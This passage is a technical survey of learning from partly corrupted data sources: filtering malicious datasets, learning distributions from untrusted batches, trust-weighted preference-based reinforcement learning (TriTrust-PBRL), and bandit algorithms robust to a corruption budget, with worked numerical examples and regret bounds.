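Suppose the learner must choose between two classifiers. Classifier A has a true error of 0.20 and B has 0.25. Ten sources each supply $n$ labelled messages, and three want the learner to choose B. If those three fill their datasets with messages that B gets right and A gets wrong, the average error over all ten datasets is 0.44 for A and 0.175 for B. A learner that merges the data therefore picks B, however large the datasets are.

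The filter easily catches sources this crude, so bad sources must be subtler to pass. On an honest dataset, each classifier's measured error is nearly always within $s = 1.5/\sqrt{n}$ of its true error. Two honest datasets therefore differ by at most $2s$, so the learner can use $2s$ as its threshold. A bad source needs five close neighbours to pass, and only two of them can be bad, so it must be within $2s$ of an honest source and therefore within $3s$ of the true error. If all three bad sources pass, they can shift the average error of either classifier by at most $0.3 \times 3s = 0.9s$, and the gap between the classifiers by at most $1.8s$.

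| Messages per source | Honest sources lie within | Bad sources that pass lie within | Largest shift in the gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.450 | 0.270 |
| 2,500 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 90,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The true gap is 0.05. With 2,500 messages per source, the bad sources might still reverse the order, but they cannot with 10,000, because any source that lies enough to help reverse it differs too much from the honest ones to pass the check.

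The general theorem uses the same argument. Let $s(n)$ now be a margin such that, with high probability, $n$ honest examples measure the error of every predictor in $H$ to within $s(n)$. If $G$ is the set of honest sources, fixed in advance, the learner's error exceeds that of the best predictor in $H$ by at most

$$2\,s(|G|\,n) + 6\alpha\, s(n)$$

with small adjustments for the probability of failure. In many standard settings $s(n)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is of order $1/\sqrt{|G|n} + \alpha/\sqrt n$. The first term is what the learner would face with all the honest data and no adversary, and the second is the price of not knowing which sources are honest. Both go to zero as the datasets grow. With no bad sources, the learner does as well as an ordinary one would with all the data. If the adversary reads all the datasets before choosing which to corrupt, the proof gives $\alpha^{1/4}$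 in place of $\alpha$ in the second term, which Konstantinov and colleagues suspect is an artefact of their method. The theorem ignores computing time, and finding the largest gap over a rich set of predictors can be hard.

They also conclude that an honest party gains by sharing data even when some participants are malicious, but the constants in the bound support this only when few are. A party that trains alone on its own $n$ examples has a bound of $2s(n)$. If $s(n)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, sharing among ten parties gives a bound of about $1.3s(n)$ with one malicious party and $2.6s(n)$ with three. With three, the guarantee is weaker than for training alone, although actual results could still be better.

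*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data* (2025) is more cautious about sharing. It studies participants who train a model together while some of them behave arbitrarily. In its bounds, the bad participants add an error that more data does not remove. A participant that trains alone also has a lasting error if its data differ from everyone else's. The paper therefore recommends cooperation when honest participants have few examples and quite different data, and finds it unnecessary when their data follow the same distribution.

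### Why the learner must know where each example came from

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no method can clean the merged data without knowing which source supplied which example. Suppose ten sources, three of them bad, each supply 1,000 messages, and 21% of honest messages are sarcastic complaints, all harmless. The seven honest sources then contribute about 1,500 sarcastic complaints labelled harmless. The bad sources supply 3,000 messages in total, so they can include 1,500 sarcastic complaints labelled harmful.

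The merged dataset now contains equal numbers of both labels. It would look the same if sarcastic complaints were really harmful and the bad sources had labelled them harmless. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, so any guess is wrong in one of them, and the learner then errs on 21% of messages. The theorem covers every learner that merges the data first and every set $H$ containing two predictors that agree on one input and disagree on another. For each such learner and set, some data distribution and adversary push the error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with probability greater than 1/20. With three bad sources in ten, this bound is 5.4%, and larger datasets do not reduce it.

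Seven sources label sarcastic complaints harmless and three label them harmful, so if we know which source each example came from, a majority vote by source gives the right answer. The bad sources are also easy to spot, because they had to fill half of their datasets with sarcastic complaints to balance the numbers of harmless and harmful labels.

### Why more sources cannot replace larger ones

Source labels do not help the learner with a kind of message so rare that most datasets contain no examples of it. Suppose one harmless kind of message has a probability of $\alpha/(2n)$, or 0.00015 when $\alpha = 0.3$ and $n = 1{,}000$. Ten honest datasets would contain 1.5 such messages on average, so usually no more than three of them would have any. The adversary copies each honest dataset that includes one and flips the label on that message alone. Each honest dataset with the message labeled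 harmless then has a matching copy with it labeled harmful, and the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

Larger datasets would break the tie. With 10,000 messages per source, about 78% of honest sources would contain the message, or five or six out of seven, and three bad sources could not match them all. Adding more sources of the original size would not help. Out of 1,000 sources, about 98 of the 700 honest ones would contain the message, and the adversary would have 300 datasets in which to make copies.

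Konstantinov and colleagues use this construction to prove a lower bound. For any learner, there is a distribution and an adversary for which the error exceeds $\alpha/(8n)$ with probability greater than 1/20, regardless of the number of sources. If the share of bad sources, $\alpha$, stays constant, the error can therefore approach its minimum only if the number of examples per source, $n$, grows. Adding honest sources does help when the number of bad sources stays constant, because $\alpha$ then falls. The lower bound shrinks like $1/n$ and the usual upper bound like $1/\sqrt n$, so there is still a gap between them.

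### Many sources with little data each

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, had already found a similar limit for a simpler task. In their example, a phone keyboard estimates the probability of each word that people might mean by a given typo. Each person supplies a small batch of $n$ samples, and a share $\alpha$ of the batches is malicious.

A learner that ignores which batch each sample came from can be off by about $\alpha$. Suppose two possible word distributions differ by $\gamma$, meaning that an adversary can turn one into the other by changing a share $\gamma$ of individual samples. Whole batches of $n$ samples are easier to tell apart, because their distributions differ by about $\gamma\sqrt n$ as long as $\gamma\sqrt n$ is small. An adversary who controls a share $\alpha$ of the batches can therefore hide only differences of about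 $\alpha/\sqrt n$. With 1% of batches malicious and 10,000 samples in each, the unavoidable error falls from the order of 0.01 to 0.0001. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can do better than order $\alpha/\sqrt n$, even with infinitely many batches.

Their own algorithms were too slow for large problems, since one of them examined every possible subset of words. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, gave a method that can trade error for running time, and Jain and Orlitsky found a polynomial-time algorithm that roughly matches the limit. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, reach an error of order $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/n}$ in polynomial time when $\alpha$ is small, and they also convert their method into one that protects each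 person's data. The extra factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ is about 2 when 1% of batches are bad. They prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that use the data only through estimated averages, cannot remove this factor in general.

The method detects bad batches by how much the batches vary. Suppose a word has a true probability of 0.50 and each batch has 10,000 samples. The word's frequency has a standard deviation of 0.005 across honest batches. If 1% of batches report 0.55 instead, the overall average moves by only 0.0005, but the variance between batches roughly doubles. The algorithm looks for a way to replace a small share of the batches so that, for every subset of words at once, the batches vary no more than honest sampling would produce. Bad batches that are close enough to the truth to avoid detection have little effect on the average.

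All the guarantees for comparing sources with one another hold only if most sources are honest. Without an honest majority, the learner needs verified data or must settle for a list of candidate answers, as in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025). The honest sources must also resemble one another. If honest batches come from distributions up to $\omega$ away from the target, the error bound of Kamath and colleagues grows by an amount proportional to $\omega$, and Qiao and Valiant show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

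A filter based on discrepancy may discard an honest source along with the corrupt ones if that source differs from the rest because it serves unusual users. In one of their Amazon tests, Konstantinov and Lampert trained a classifier for book reviews with help from reviews of other books and of products such as USB drives. The method learned to ignore the products that didn't help, although their reviews were genuine. This suited a classifier of book reviews, but a learner meant to serve every kind of customer would have lost honest data.

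## Preference experts to trust, ignore or invert: TriTrust-PBRL

A learner that discards a corrupt source also loses any useful information in its feedback. If an expert consistently prefers the worse of two options, the learner can instead reverse that expert's answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called TriTrust-PBRL, which learns a reward together with a global trust weight for each expert that can be negative.

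PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. An expert watches two short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, called trajectories, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to give preferred clips higher scores, and the robot's controller, or policy, trains to earn high scores. TriTrust-PBRL assumes that expert $k$ prefers clip $\tau_i$ to clip $\tau_j$ with probability

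$$P(\tau_i \succ_k \tau_j) = \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R), \qquad \Delta R = R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha_k$ is the trust in expert $k$. With $\alpha_k = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. An expert with $\alpha_k = 0$ picks at random, and one with a negative $\alpha_k$ tends to prefer the worse clip. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, a vote for the first clip from an expert with a trust of −1 has the same effect as a vote for the second clip from an expert with a trust of 1. Negative trust therefore amounts to swapping the expert's labels.

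Before TriTrust-PBRL, *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gave adversarial users a negative accuracy when combining rankings, which avoids searching through every possible set of adversaries. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as TriTrust-PBRL for a fixed list of items. TriTrust-PBRL applies it to a reward model that can also score clips nobody has compared.

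### Why trust rises, stays near zero or turns negative

Let $y$ be 1 if the expert prefers the first clip and 0 otherwise. The reward model and the trust values both train on the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$\ell = -y \ln \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - (1-y)\ln\big(1 - \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R)\big)$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the product $\alpha_k \Delta R$ is $\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - y$, the gap between the prediction and the answer. By the chain rule,

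$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha_k} = \big(\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - y\big)\,\Delta R$$

Gradient descent moves $\alpha_k$ opposite to the gradient, so a negative gradient raises trust. Suppose the reward model is already right and the better clip in every pair scores exactly 1 higher. The table shows what happens to three experts whose trust starts at zero, where the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred.

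| Expert | How often they prefer the better clip | Average gradient at zero trust | Trust settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 73% | −0.23 | 1 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted | 27% | +0.23 | −1 |

If the random expert's trust drifts up to 0.5, the model predicts that the expert will prefer the better clip 62% of the time, but the expert does so only 50% of the time. The gradient therefore becomes +0.12, and trust falls again. In a revised version of the paper, Hosseini and colleagues prove that a random expert's expected update always moves trust back toward zero, whatever the reward gaps.

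Shejole and colleagues get the same separation from a formula instead of many small steps. If $d_i$ is the reward of the item a worker chose minus the reward of the item they rejected in comparison $i$, their update for the worker's trust is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where the $\kappa_i$ are positive numbers computed from the current estimates. The numerator is positive for a worker who mostly chooses better items, near zero for one who guesses and negative for one who mostly chooses worse items.

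In the table, trust settles at the log-odds of preferring the better clip, which is also the best weight for an annotator with a fixed error rate. In TriTrust-PBRL, however, the error rate falls as the gap between the two clips grows. An expert who clicks carelessly on a quarter of comparisons, including the obvious ones, does not fit this pattern well. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that Shejole and colleagues call the closest to theirs, fits that expert better because it gives each worker a fixed chance of answering as if the rewards were reversed.

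### Three changes that make training stable

An expert who always prefers the better clip has no finite trust value at which training stops, because a higher $\alpha_k$ always brings the prediction closer to 100%. As $\alpha_k$ grows, $\sigma$ flattens out and the reward model stops receiving useful gradients. Hosseini and colleagues therefore pass trust through a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1:

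$$\tilde\alpha_k = \tanh(\alpha_k)$$

Early in training there is a different problem. The gradient for trust contains the reward gap as a factor, and the gradient for the reward gap contains trust. If both start near zero, neither changes quickly. The second change divides every trust value by the largest one in absolute size, so at least one expert always has a trust of 1 or −1:

$$\bar\alpha_k = \frac{\tilde\alpha_k}{\max_j |\tilde\alpha_j|}$$

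The third change keeps the reward model from fitting random answers. It multiplies the loss on each of expert $k$'s comparisons by a confidence weight, where $K$ is the number of experts:

$$w_k = \frac{K\,|\tilde\alpha_k|}{\sum_j |\tilde\alpha_j|}$$

Suppose four experts have the following trust values early in training. The last column is the confidence weight times the normalised trust, which gives the strength and direction of each expert's effect on the reward model.

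| Expert | $\tilde\alpha_k$ | $\bar\alpha_k$ | $w_k$ | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −0.020 | −0.67 | 1.13 | −0.75 |

Expert 3 has one thirtieth of expert 1's trust but only one nine-hundredth of the effect, because trust enters the calculation twice. Expert 4 has as much effect as expert 2, in the opposite direction.

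Normalised trust only compares experts with one another. If every expert answered at random, one of them would still have a trust of 1 or −1, so a high value is no evidence that the panel is reliable.

### What the comparisons can identify

The preference probabilities depend only on the product $\alpha_k \Delta R$, so different combinations of rewards and trust can explain the same data. Hosseini and colleagues prove how much ambiguity remains under two conditions. First, the comparisons made by experts with nonzero trust must link all the clips into one connected network. Second, chains of shared comparisons must connect all of those experts, and the two clips in each shared comparison must differ in reward. Then any two explanations that give the same probabilities satisfy

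$$R'(\tau) = a\,R(\tau) + b, \qquad \alpha'_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{a}, \qquad a \neq 0$$

Without the second condition, an expert's trust and the rewards of the clips only they have seen can change together and still fit the same comparisons. Suppose expert 1 compares only clips A and B, and prefers A 73% of the time. Expert 2 compares only B and C, and prefers B 73% of the time. Both could be reliable, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. But expert 2 could also be inverted, with rewards of 2, 1 and 2. If expert 2 also compares A and B, the learner can choose between these explanations by checking whether the two experts agree on that pair.

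Normalising trust leaves only $a = 1$ and $a = -1$. Setting $a = -1$ flips the sign of every reward and every trust value, and it fits the data equally well no matter how many comparisons there are. Agreement-based estimates of annotator accuracy have the same ambiguity. The ambiguity matters more here because a robot that trains on a reversed reward learns to do the task as badly as it can.

### What selects the right sign

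The data cannot determine the sign, so the sign depends on how training starts. Every expert begins with a trust of 0.01, which becomes 1 after normalisation, so all the experts count equally at first. In the revised version, the reward model initially scores every clip as zero, which makes all the reward gaps zero. Trust therefore cannot change until the reward model has learned to score clips differently.

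With three reliable experts and one inverted one, the first updates move the rewards in the right direction, at half the strength of updates from four reliable experts. The inverted expert's preferences then disagree with the rewards, and that expert's trust falls below zero. With one reliable expert and three inverted ones, the rewards first move in the wrong direction, and the reliable expert ends up with negative trust. Random experts' preferences roughly cancel out, so the reliable experts need to outnumber the inverted ones but do not have to make up half the panel.

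Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated experts and a simple reward function, using 200 runs per setting. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true one. The table shows the percentage of correct runs by the typical size of the reward gaps before training.

| Panel | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 34.5 | 16.0 |
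| 2 reliable, 1 inverted, 1 random | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 60.5 | 81.5 |

They report that a standard neural network starts with gaps of about 0.25 to 0.5, and that the method nearly always works in this range if reliable experts outnumber inverted ones. With much larger gaps, it fails even when no expert is inverted. This is probably because the initial scores are random, so every expert seems to answer at random and every trust value is pulled towards zero. Trust starts just above zero, and dividing by the largest value makes the first steps about 100 times larger, so all the trust values can overshoot and turn negative together. The reward model would then learn the opposite of what most experts prefer. That would also explain why large initial gaps help when three of the four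 experts are inverted.

In another simulation with three reliable experts, the trust assigned to a fourth expert depended on how consistently their preferences were reversed. It settled at a negative value when the preferences were fully or weakly reversed, near zero when the expert flipped half of their answers at random, and slightly above zero when they flipped a quarter of them.

A few comparisons with known answers could also determine the sign. Crowd-BT starts from each worker's accuracy on a gold-standard set of comparisons, although Shejole and colleagues point out that buyers often don't have such a set.

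### Why it helps to know who gave each answer

Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust-PBRL on PEBBLE, a 2021 method that alternates between collecting preferences, updating the reward model and training the policy. PEBBLE gives every expert the same weight. Two more baselines, both from 2024, extend PEBBLE to handle bad labels. RIME compares each label with the reward model's current prediction, drops labels that disagree with it and flips those that disagree very strongly. MCP trains on blends of labelled comparisons so that any one wrong label has less effect. Neither method uses information about which expert gave a label.

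Knowing which expert gave each answer is very useful early in training. Suppose the reward model predicts reliable answers correctly only 60% of the time. Reliable experts then contradict it 40% of the time and inverted experts 60%, so a single contradiction is weak evidence that an expert is inverted. But over 100 answers, a reliable expert contradicts it about 40 times and an inverted one about 60 times, a difference of about four standard deviations. A learner that tracks who gave each answer can therefore identify the inverted expert long before it could reliably pick out individual wrong labels.

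We can estimate how much this should help from the share $\varepsilon$ of labels that are wrong. The average signal in a close comparison is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so the labels are worth only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much as the same number of reliable ones. In a panel of four, one inverted expert gives $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and one random expert gives $\varepsilon = 0.125$ because half of their answers are right by chance. The table shows what the panel's labels are worth relative to those of four reliable experts.

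| Fourth expert | All labels weighted equally | Fourth expert ignored | Trust learned perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Random | 56% | 75% | 75% |

So signed trust should help much more when the fourth expert gives inverted preferences than when that expert answers randomly. Equal weights should still produce the right order with enough data, so they are most harmful when feedback is limited.

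### Tests on simulated robots

In the first version of the paper, Hosseini and colleagues used four simulated experts, three reliable and one either inverted or random. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to show what was achievable.

On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a target area, TriTrust-PBRL did almost as well as the policy trained on the true reward, despite the inverted expert. PEBBLE failed to learn the task, and *RIME* and MCP fell in between. Every method did better when a random expert replaced the inverted one. TriTrust-PBRL and *RIME* then did about equally well for much of training, with TriTrust-PBRL ahead towards the end. Both beat PEBBLE and MCP by a wide margin.

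The inverted expert hurt the baselines even more on Door-Open. TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. On Cheetah-Run, TriTrust-PBRL beat the baselines when one expert was inverted but didn't match the policy trained on the true reward. With one random expert, it did no better than the baselines. The trust values on this task were still changing when training ended, and Hosseini and colleagues think longer training would help.

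As estimated above, learned trust helped most against an inverted expert. The tests also favour TriTrust-PBRL, because their inverted expert reverses every preference, exactly as the method assumes. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that *RIME* and MCP were not built for such an expert. Someone who misread the instructions and always marked the worse clip would behave this way, but the tests included no human experts, so they do not show how often this happens.

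On a fourth task, Walker-Walk, Hosseini and colleagues tested many panels of five experts and gave the learner 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. With five reliable experts, or four reliable and one random, the walker did well with 500 to 1,000 comparisons. With two reliable and three random, it did moderately well with 500 to 1,000 and needed 10,000 to do well. With several inverted experts, it did badly with 500 to 1,000, and when inverted experts dominated the panel, more comparisons did not help. This is expected given the sign ambiguity, because extra comparisons only make the learner more certain of the reversed reward.

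Results for some mixed panels improved sharply at 5,000 comparisons and then got worse at 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model led the policy to collect less useful clips, which made later feedback less valuable. Random variation between runs could also explain some of these drops.

### Experts who never label the same pair

Each expert in the robot tests labelled a different set of pairs, so the second condition of the identifiability theorem did not hold. Trust still separated as expected. Hosseini and colleagues remark that the method works in more cases than the theorem covers, but the theorem does not explain why.

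The likely explanation is that the reward model generalises from one clip to another. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as a walker's speed and posture, with weights $\theta$. The learner can then estimate $\alpha_k\theta$ from expert $k$'s labels alone. The estimates for reliable experts point in roughly the same direction, the estimate for an inverted expert points the opposite way, and the estimate for a random expert is near zero. The learner can compare these estimates even if the experts never saw the same pair. A neural network also shares information between clips, but it may not share enough for this comparison to work. If one expert judged only how the robot approaches a door and another only how it turns the handle, their labels might have too little in common to compare.

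The method also uses a single trust value for each expert, which Hosseini and colleagues name as a limitation. Their example is an expert who judges very different clips well but is less reliable on similar ones near the end of a task. The model already predicts more mistakes when rewards are close, so this is a problem only if the expert makes even more than predicted. An expert who is reliable on half of the comparisons and inverted on the other half would cause more trouble. Their average trust would be near zero, so the learner would ignore them, although trust that varied with the context could make all of their answers useful.

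## Bandits with a total corruption budget

TriTrust-PBRL requires a record of which expert gave each answer. A website that counts clicks on an advertisement often can't tell genuine visitors from automated ones, so it can't assign trust to individual visitors. It can still learn if the total error is limited. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, that limit is the corruption budget $C$, and the adversary must alter each round's rewards before the learner draws an arm.

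The example in this section has $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, a corruption budget of $C = 50$, and two arms. Arm A has an average true reward of 0.6, and arm B has 0.4. If a learner always picks B, its expected total true reward is therefore 2,000 lower than if it always picks A.

### How a small budget misleads an ordinary learner

Active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, tries the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average falls below another's by more than a set margin, which shrinks as reports accumulate. In the example, a margin of $5.2/\sqrt n$ after $n$ reports on each arm keeps the risk of dropping A by bad luck to about 5%. With uncorrupted rewards, A leads by about 0.2, and the margin falls to 0.2 after 676 reports on each arm. The learner then drops B, having lost about 135.

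Now suppose that for the first 56 rounds the adversary turns every reward from A into 0 and every reward from B into 1. After 28 reports on each arm, B leads by 1, which exceeds the margin of 0.98, so the learner drops A. It picks B in every remaining round and loses 1,994 in total. The adversary uses about 34 of its budget of 50.

Optimistic algorithms have the same weakness. The best known, UCB (upper confidence bound), always picks the arm with the highest plausible value given the reports. It never permanently drops an arm, but it tries an arm that looks bad only about $\log T$ times. Its choices are predictable, so the adversary can corrupt each of those tries. Any learner with very low regret can use only a few rounds on arms that look bad, so it must judge them from few reports.

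A learner that knows $C$ can protect itself by widening the margin. Corruption of 50 can shift an average over $n$ reports by at most $50/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues add $C/n$ to each arm's confidence interval. In the example, the margin becomes $5.2/\sqrt n + 100/n$. The table shows the regret if the averages otherwise match their expected values.

| Learner | No corruption | Corruption of up to 50 |
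|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elimination | 135 | 1,994 |
| Elimination with wider margins | 302 | 375 |

The wider margins prevent the disaster, but they more than double the regret when nobody corrupts anything. They also require a value for $C$.

### Layers that receive few of the errors

To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability $1/C$ and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary must alter rewards before it knows which copy will receive them, so the slow copy receives at most 1 unit of corruption on average, and no more than about 6 with 95% probability. The slow copy's margins therefore only need to be slightly wider than usual. When it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too.

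If $C$ is unknown, the learner runs about $\log_2 T$ copies, called layers, and picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Some layer will be slow enough to tolerate whatever corruption occurs. The table shows four of the 13 layers in the example.

| Layer | Chance of being picked | Rounds out of 10,000 | Average corruption received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1,250 | 6.3 |
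| 6 | 1/64 | 156 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 20 | 0.1 |

Layer 6 is the fastest layer that receives less than 1 unit on average. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it as well. If layer 1 has wrongly dropped A, layer 6 will eventually drop B, so layer 1 will drop B too. Layer 1 then has no arms left, and the learner uses the remaining arms in the next slower layer that has any.

The drawback is the wait. Separating two arms with a gap of $\Delta$ takes about $\log T/\Delta^2$ reports, and a layer that runs in one round out of $C$ needs $C$ times as many rounds to collect them. The faster layers may pick the wrong arm throughout that time. The regret is therefore multiplied by $C$, and with probability $1-\delta$ it is at most of order

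$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{K C \log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

where $i^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between it and arm $i$.

In the example, layer 6 would need about 86,500 rounds to collect 676 reports on each arm, so it cannot identify the best arm within 10,000 rounds. The bound is about 83,000 even before its constant factor, far above the 2,000 that the learner could lose. It is informative only for longer runs, larger gaps or smaller budgets.

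Some dependence on $C$ is unavoidable, even if the learner knows $C$. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess which arm is better during those rounds, so it loses $C/2$ on average.

### From a multiplicative to an additive cost

Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication by $C$ with an addition, using an algorithm called BARBAR. It divides the run into epochs, each typically about four times as long as the one before. Within an epoch, the learner picks arms at random, and an arm that seemed worse than the best by $g$ in the previous epoch gets a number of tries proportional to $1/g^2$. The learner then re-estimates the gaps using only that epoch's reports. It never drops an arm for good, so honest reports can always correct a mistake.

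Suppose an epoch lasts 1,000 rounds and the adversary wants to hide A's lead of 0.2. It doesn't know when the learner will pick A, so it must lower A's reward by 0.2 in every round, at a cost of 200. The false estimates then affect the next epoch, in which the learner can lose at most 4,000 × 0.2 = 800. If A's lead were only 0.1, the adversary would pay 100 and the learner would lose at most 400. In both cases the loss is at most four times the corruption, whatever the gap, so it adds to the ordinary regret. With probability $1-\delta$, BARBAR's regret is at most of order

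$$KC + \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log\Big(\frac{K \log T}{\delta}\Big)$$

For the two arms in the example, this is about 370 before constants, compared with 83,000 for the layered algorithm. But the constants are large. With the settings used in the proof, BARBAR's first epoch would last about 17,000 rounds, so the learner would still be trying both arms equally often when the run ended at round 10,000. BARBAR's regret grows more slowly with $C$, but with these settings it would be a poor choice for a run this short.

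The factor of $K$ appears because the adversary can lengthen an epoch. If it corrupts all the reports in one epoch, every arm looks equally good, and BARBAR then gives each of the $K$ arms as many tries as it would normally give the best one. Gupta and colleagues show that their algorithm loses on the order of $KC$ in such a case, and they leave open whether another algorithm could avoid this loss.

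Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of each epoch in advance and give any spare rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. This reduces the expected regret to order $C + \sum_i \log^2 T/\Delta_i$ when $T$ is large. They present this bound as the answer to the open question, but a comparison in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) lists two earlier variants of BARBAR as also having a corruption term of $C$.

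Liu and colleagues study SAMBA, an algorithm that keeps a probability of choosing each arm and adjusts it slightly after each reward. SAMBA beat the other algorithms in their simulations. They prove regret of order $K\log T/\Delta + C/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. This bound removes one factor of $\log T$ but divides the corruption term by the gap, which raises that term from 50 to 250 in the example. The proof also requires a step size below $\Delta/(\mu^*-\Delta)$, where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward. This limit is 0.5 in the example, but a learner that doesn't know the gap can't calculate it.

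### When the adversary sees the action first

Wang and colleagues study a strong adversary, which sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward. Layers and random draws don't help against this adversary, but elimination with wider margins still works because its guarantee doesn't depend on hiding the choice. They prove regret of order $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i + KC$ when the learner knows $C$.

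They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $KC$. Suppose one arm out of ten gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The adversary changes the 1 to a 0 whenever the learner picks the good arm. All ten arms look the same, so a learner with no other information picks the good one in about a tenth of rounds. A budget of 50 therefore lasts for about 500 rounds, and the learner loses about 450 in reward. If the adversary had to choose its corruptions before the learner drew an arm, it would have to alter the good arm's reward in every round, and its budget would run out after 50 rounds.

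Not knowing $C$ increases regret much more against this adversary. Suppose B's mean reward is 0.5 and A's reported rewards average 0.4. A's true mean could be 0.4, or it could be 0.6 with the adversary subtracting 0.2 each time the learner picks A. The reports are identical, so the learner behaves the same way in both cases. If its regret is at most 25 when A's true mean is 0.4, it picks A at most 250 times, since each pick loses 0.1. When A's true mean is 0.6, the adversary therefore needs a budget of at most 250 × 0.2 = 50, and the learner loses 0.1 in at least 9,750 of the 10,000 rounds, for a total regret of at least 975.

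Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that, for any algorithm with a guaranteed regret bound without corruption, an adversary with a budget of twice that bound can force linear regret. The best possible worst-case regret without corruption is of order $\sqrt T$, so a budget of order $\sqrt T$ can force linear regret on any algorithm that achieves it. For such an algorithm, the regret that corruption adds must therefore grow at least like $C^2$, where $C$ is the budget. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this, with regret of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ up to logarithms.

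A learner could tolerate a larger unknown budget by exploring more, at the price of higher regret when the reports are honest.

### Linear contextual bandits and uncertainty weights

In a linear contextual bandit, a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers describes each available action in its context, and the action's average true reward is $\theta \cdot x$, where the weights $\theta$ are unknown. A report on one action therefore gives information about similar actions, and a false report can mislead the learner about all of them.

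Bogunovic and colleagues handle the simpler case in which the same finite list of actions is available in every round. Their learner works in epochs and chooses a small set of actions that together give information about every component of $\theta$. It plays each of them many times and averages the rewards, which limits what the adversary can do to any one average. It then drops actions that fall behind by more than a widened margin. With $k$ actions and a known $C$, the regret is at most of order

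$$\sqrt{dT\log(k/\delta)} + d^{3/2}\,C\log T$$

up to smaller factors, even if the adversary sees each action first. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $dC$.

This method needs to play the same actions repeatedly, which is impossible if the contexts keep changing. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore limit the effect of each report as it arrives. Their learner measures its uncertainty about an action $x$ by

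$$u(x) = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\, x_i x_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over past rounds and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Uncertainty is high if the learner has little evidence about actions like $x$, and falls as evidence accumulates. The learner picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, $\hat\theta \cdot x + \beta u(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how much allowance to make for uncertainty. It then gives the report on that action the weight

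$$w = \min\Big(1, \frac{\alpha}{u(x)}\Big)$$

and computes a new $\hat\theta$ by weighted regression. Here $\alpha$ is a threshold that the learner sets.

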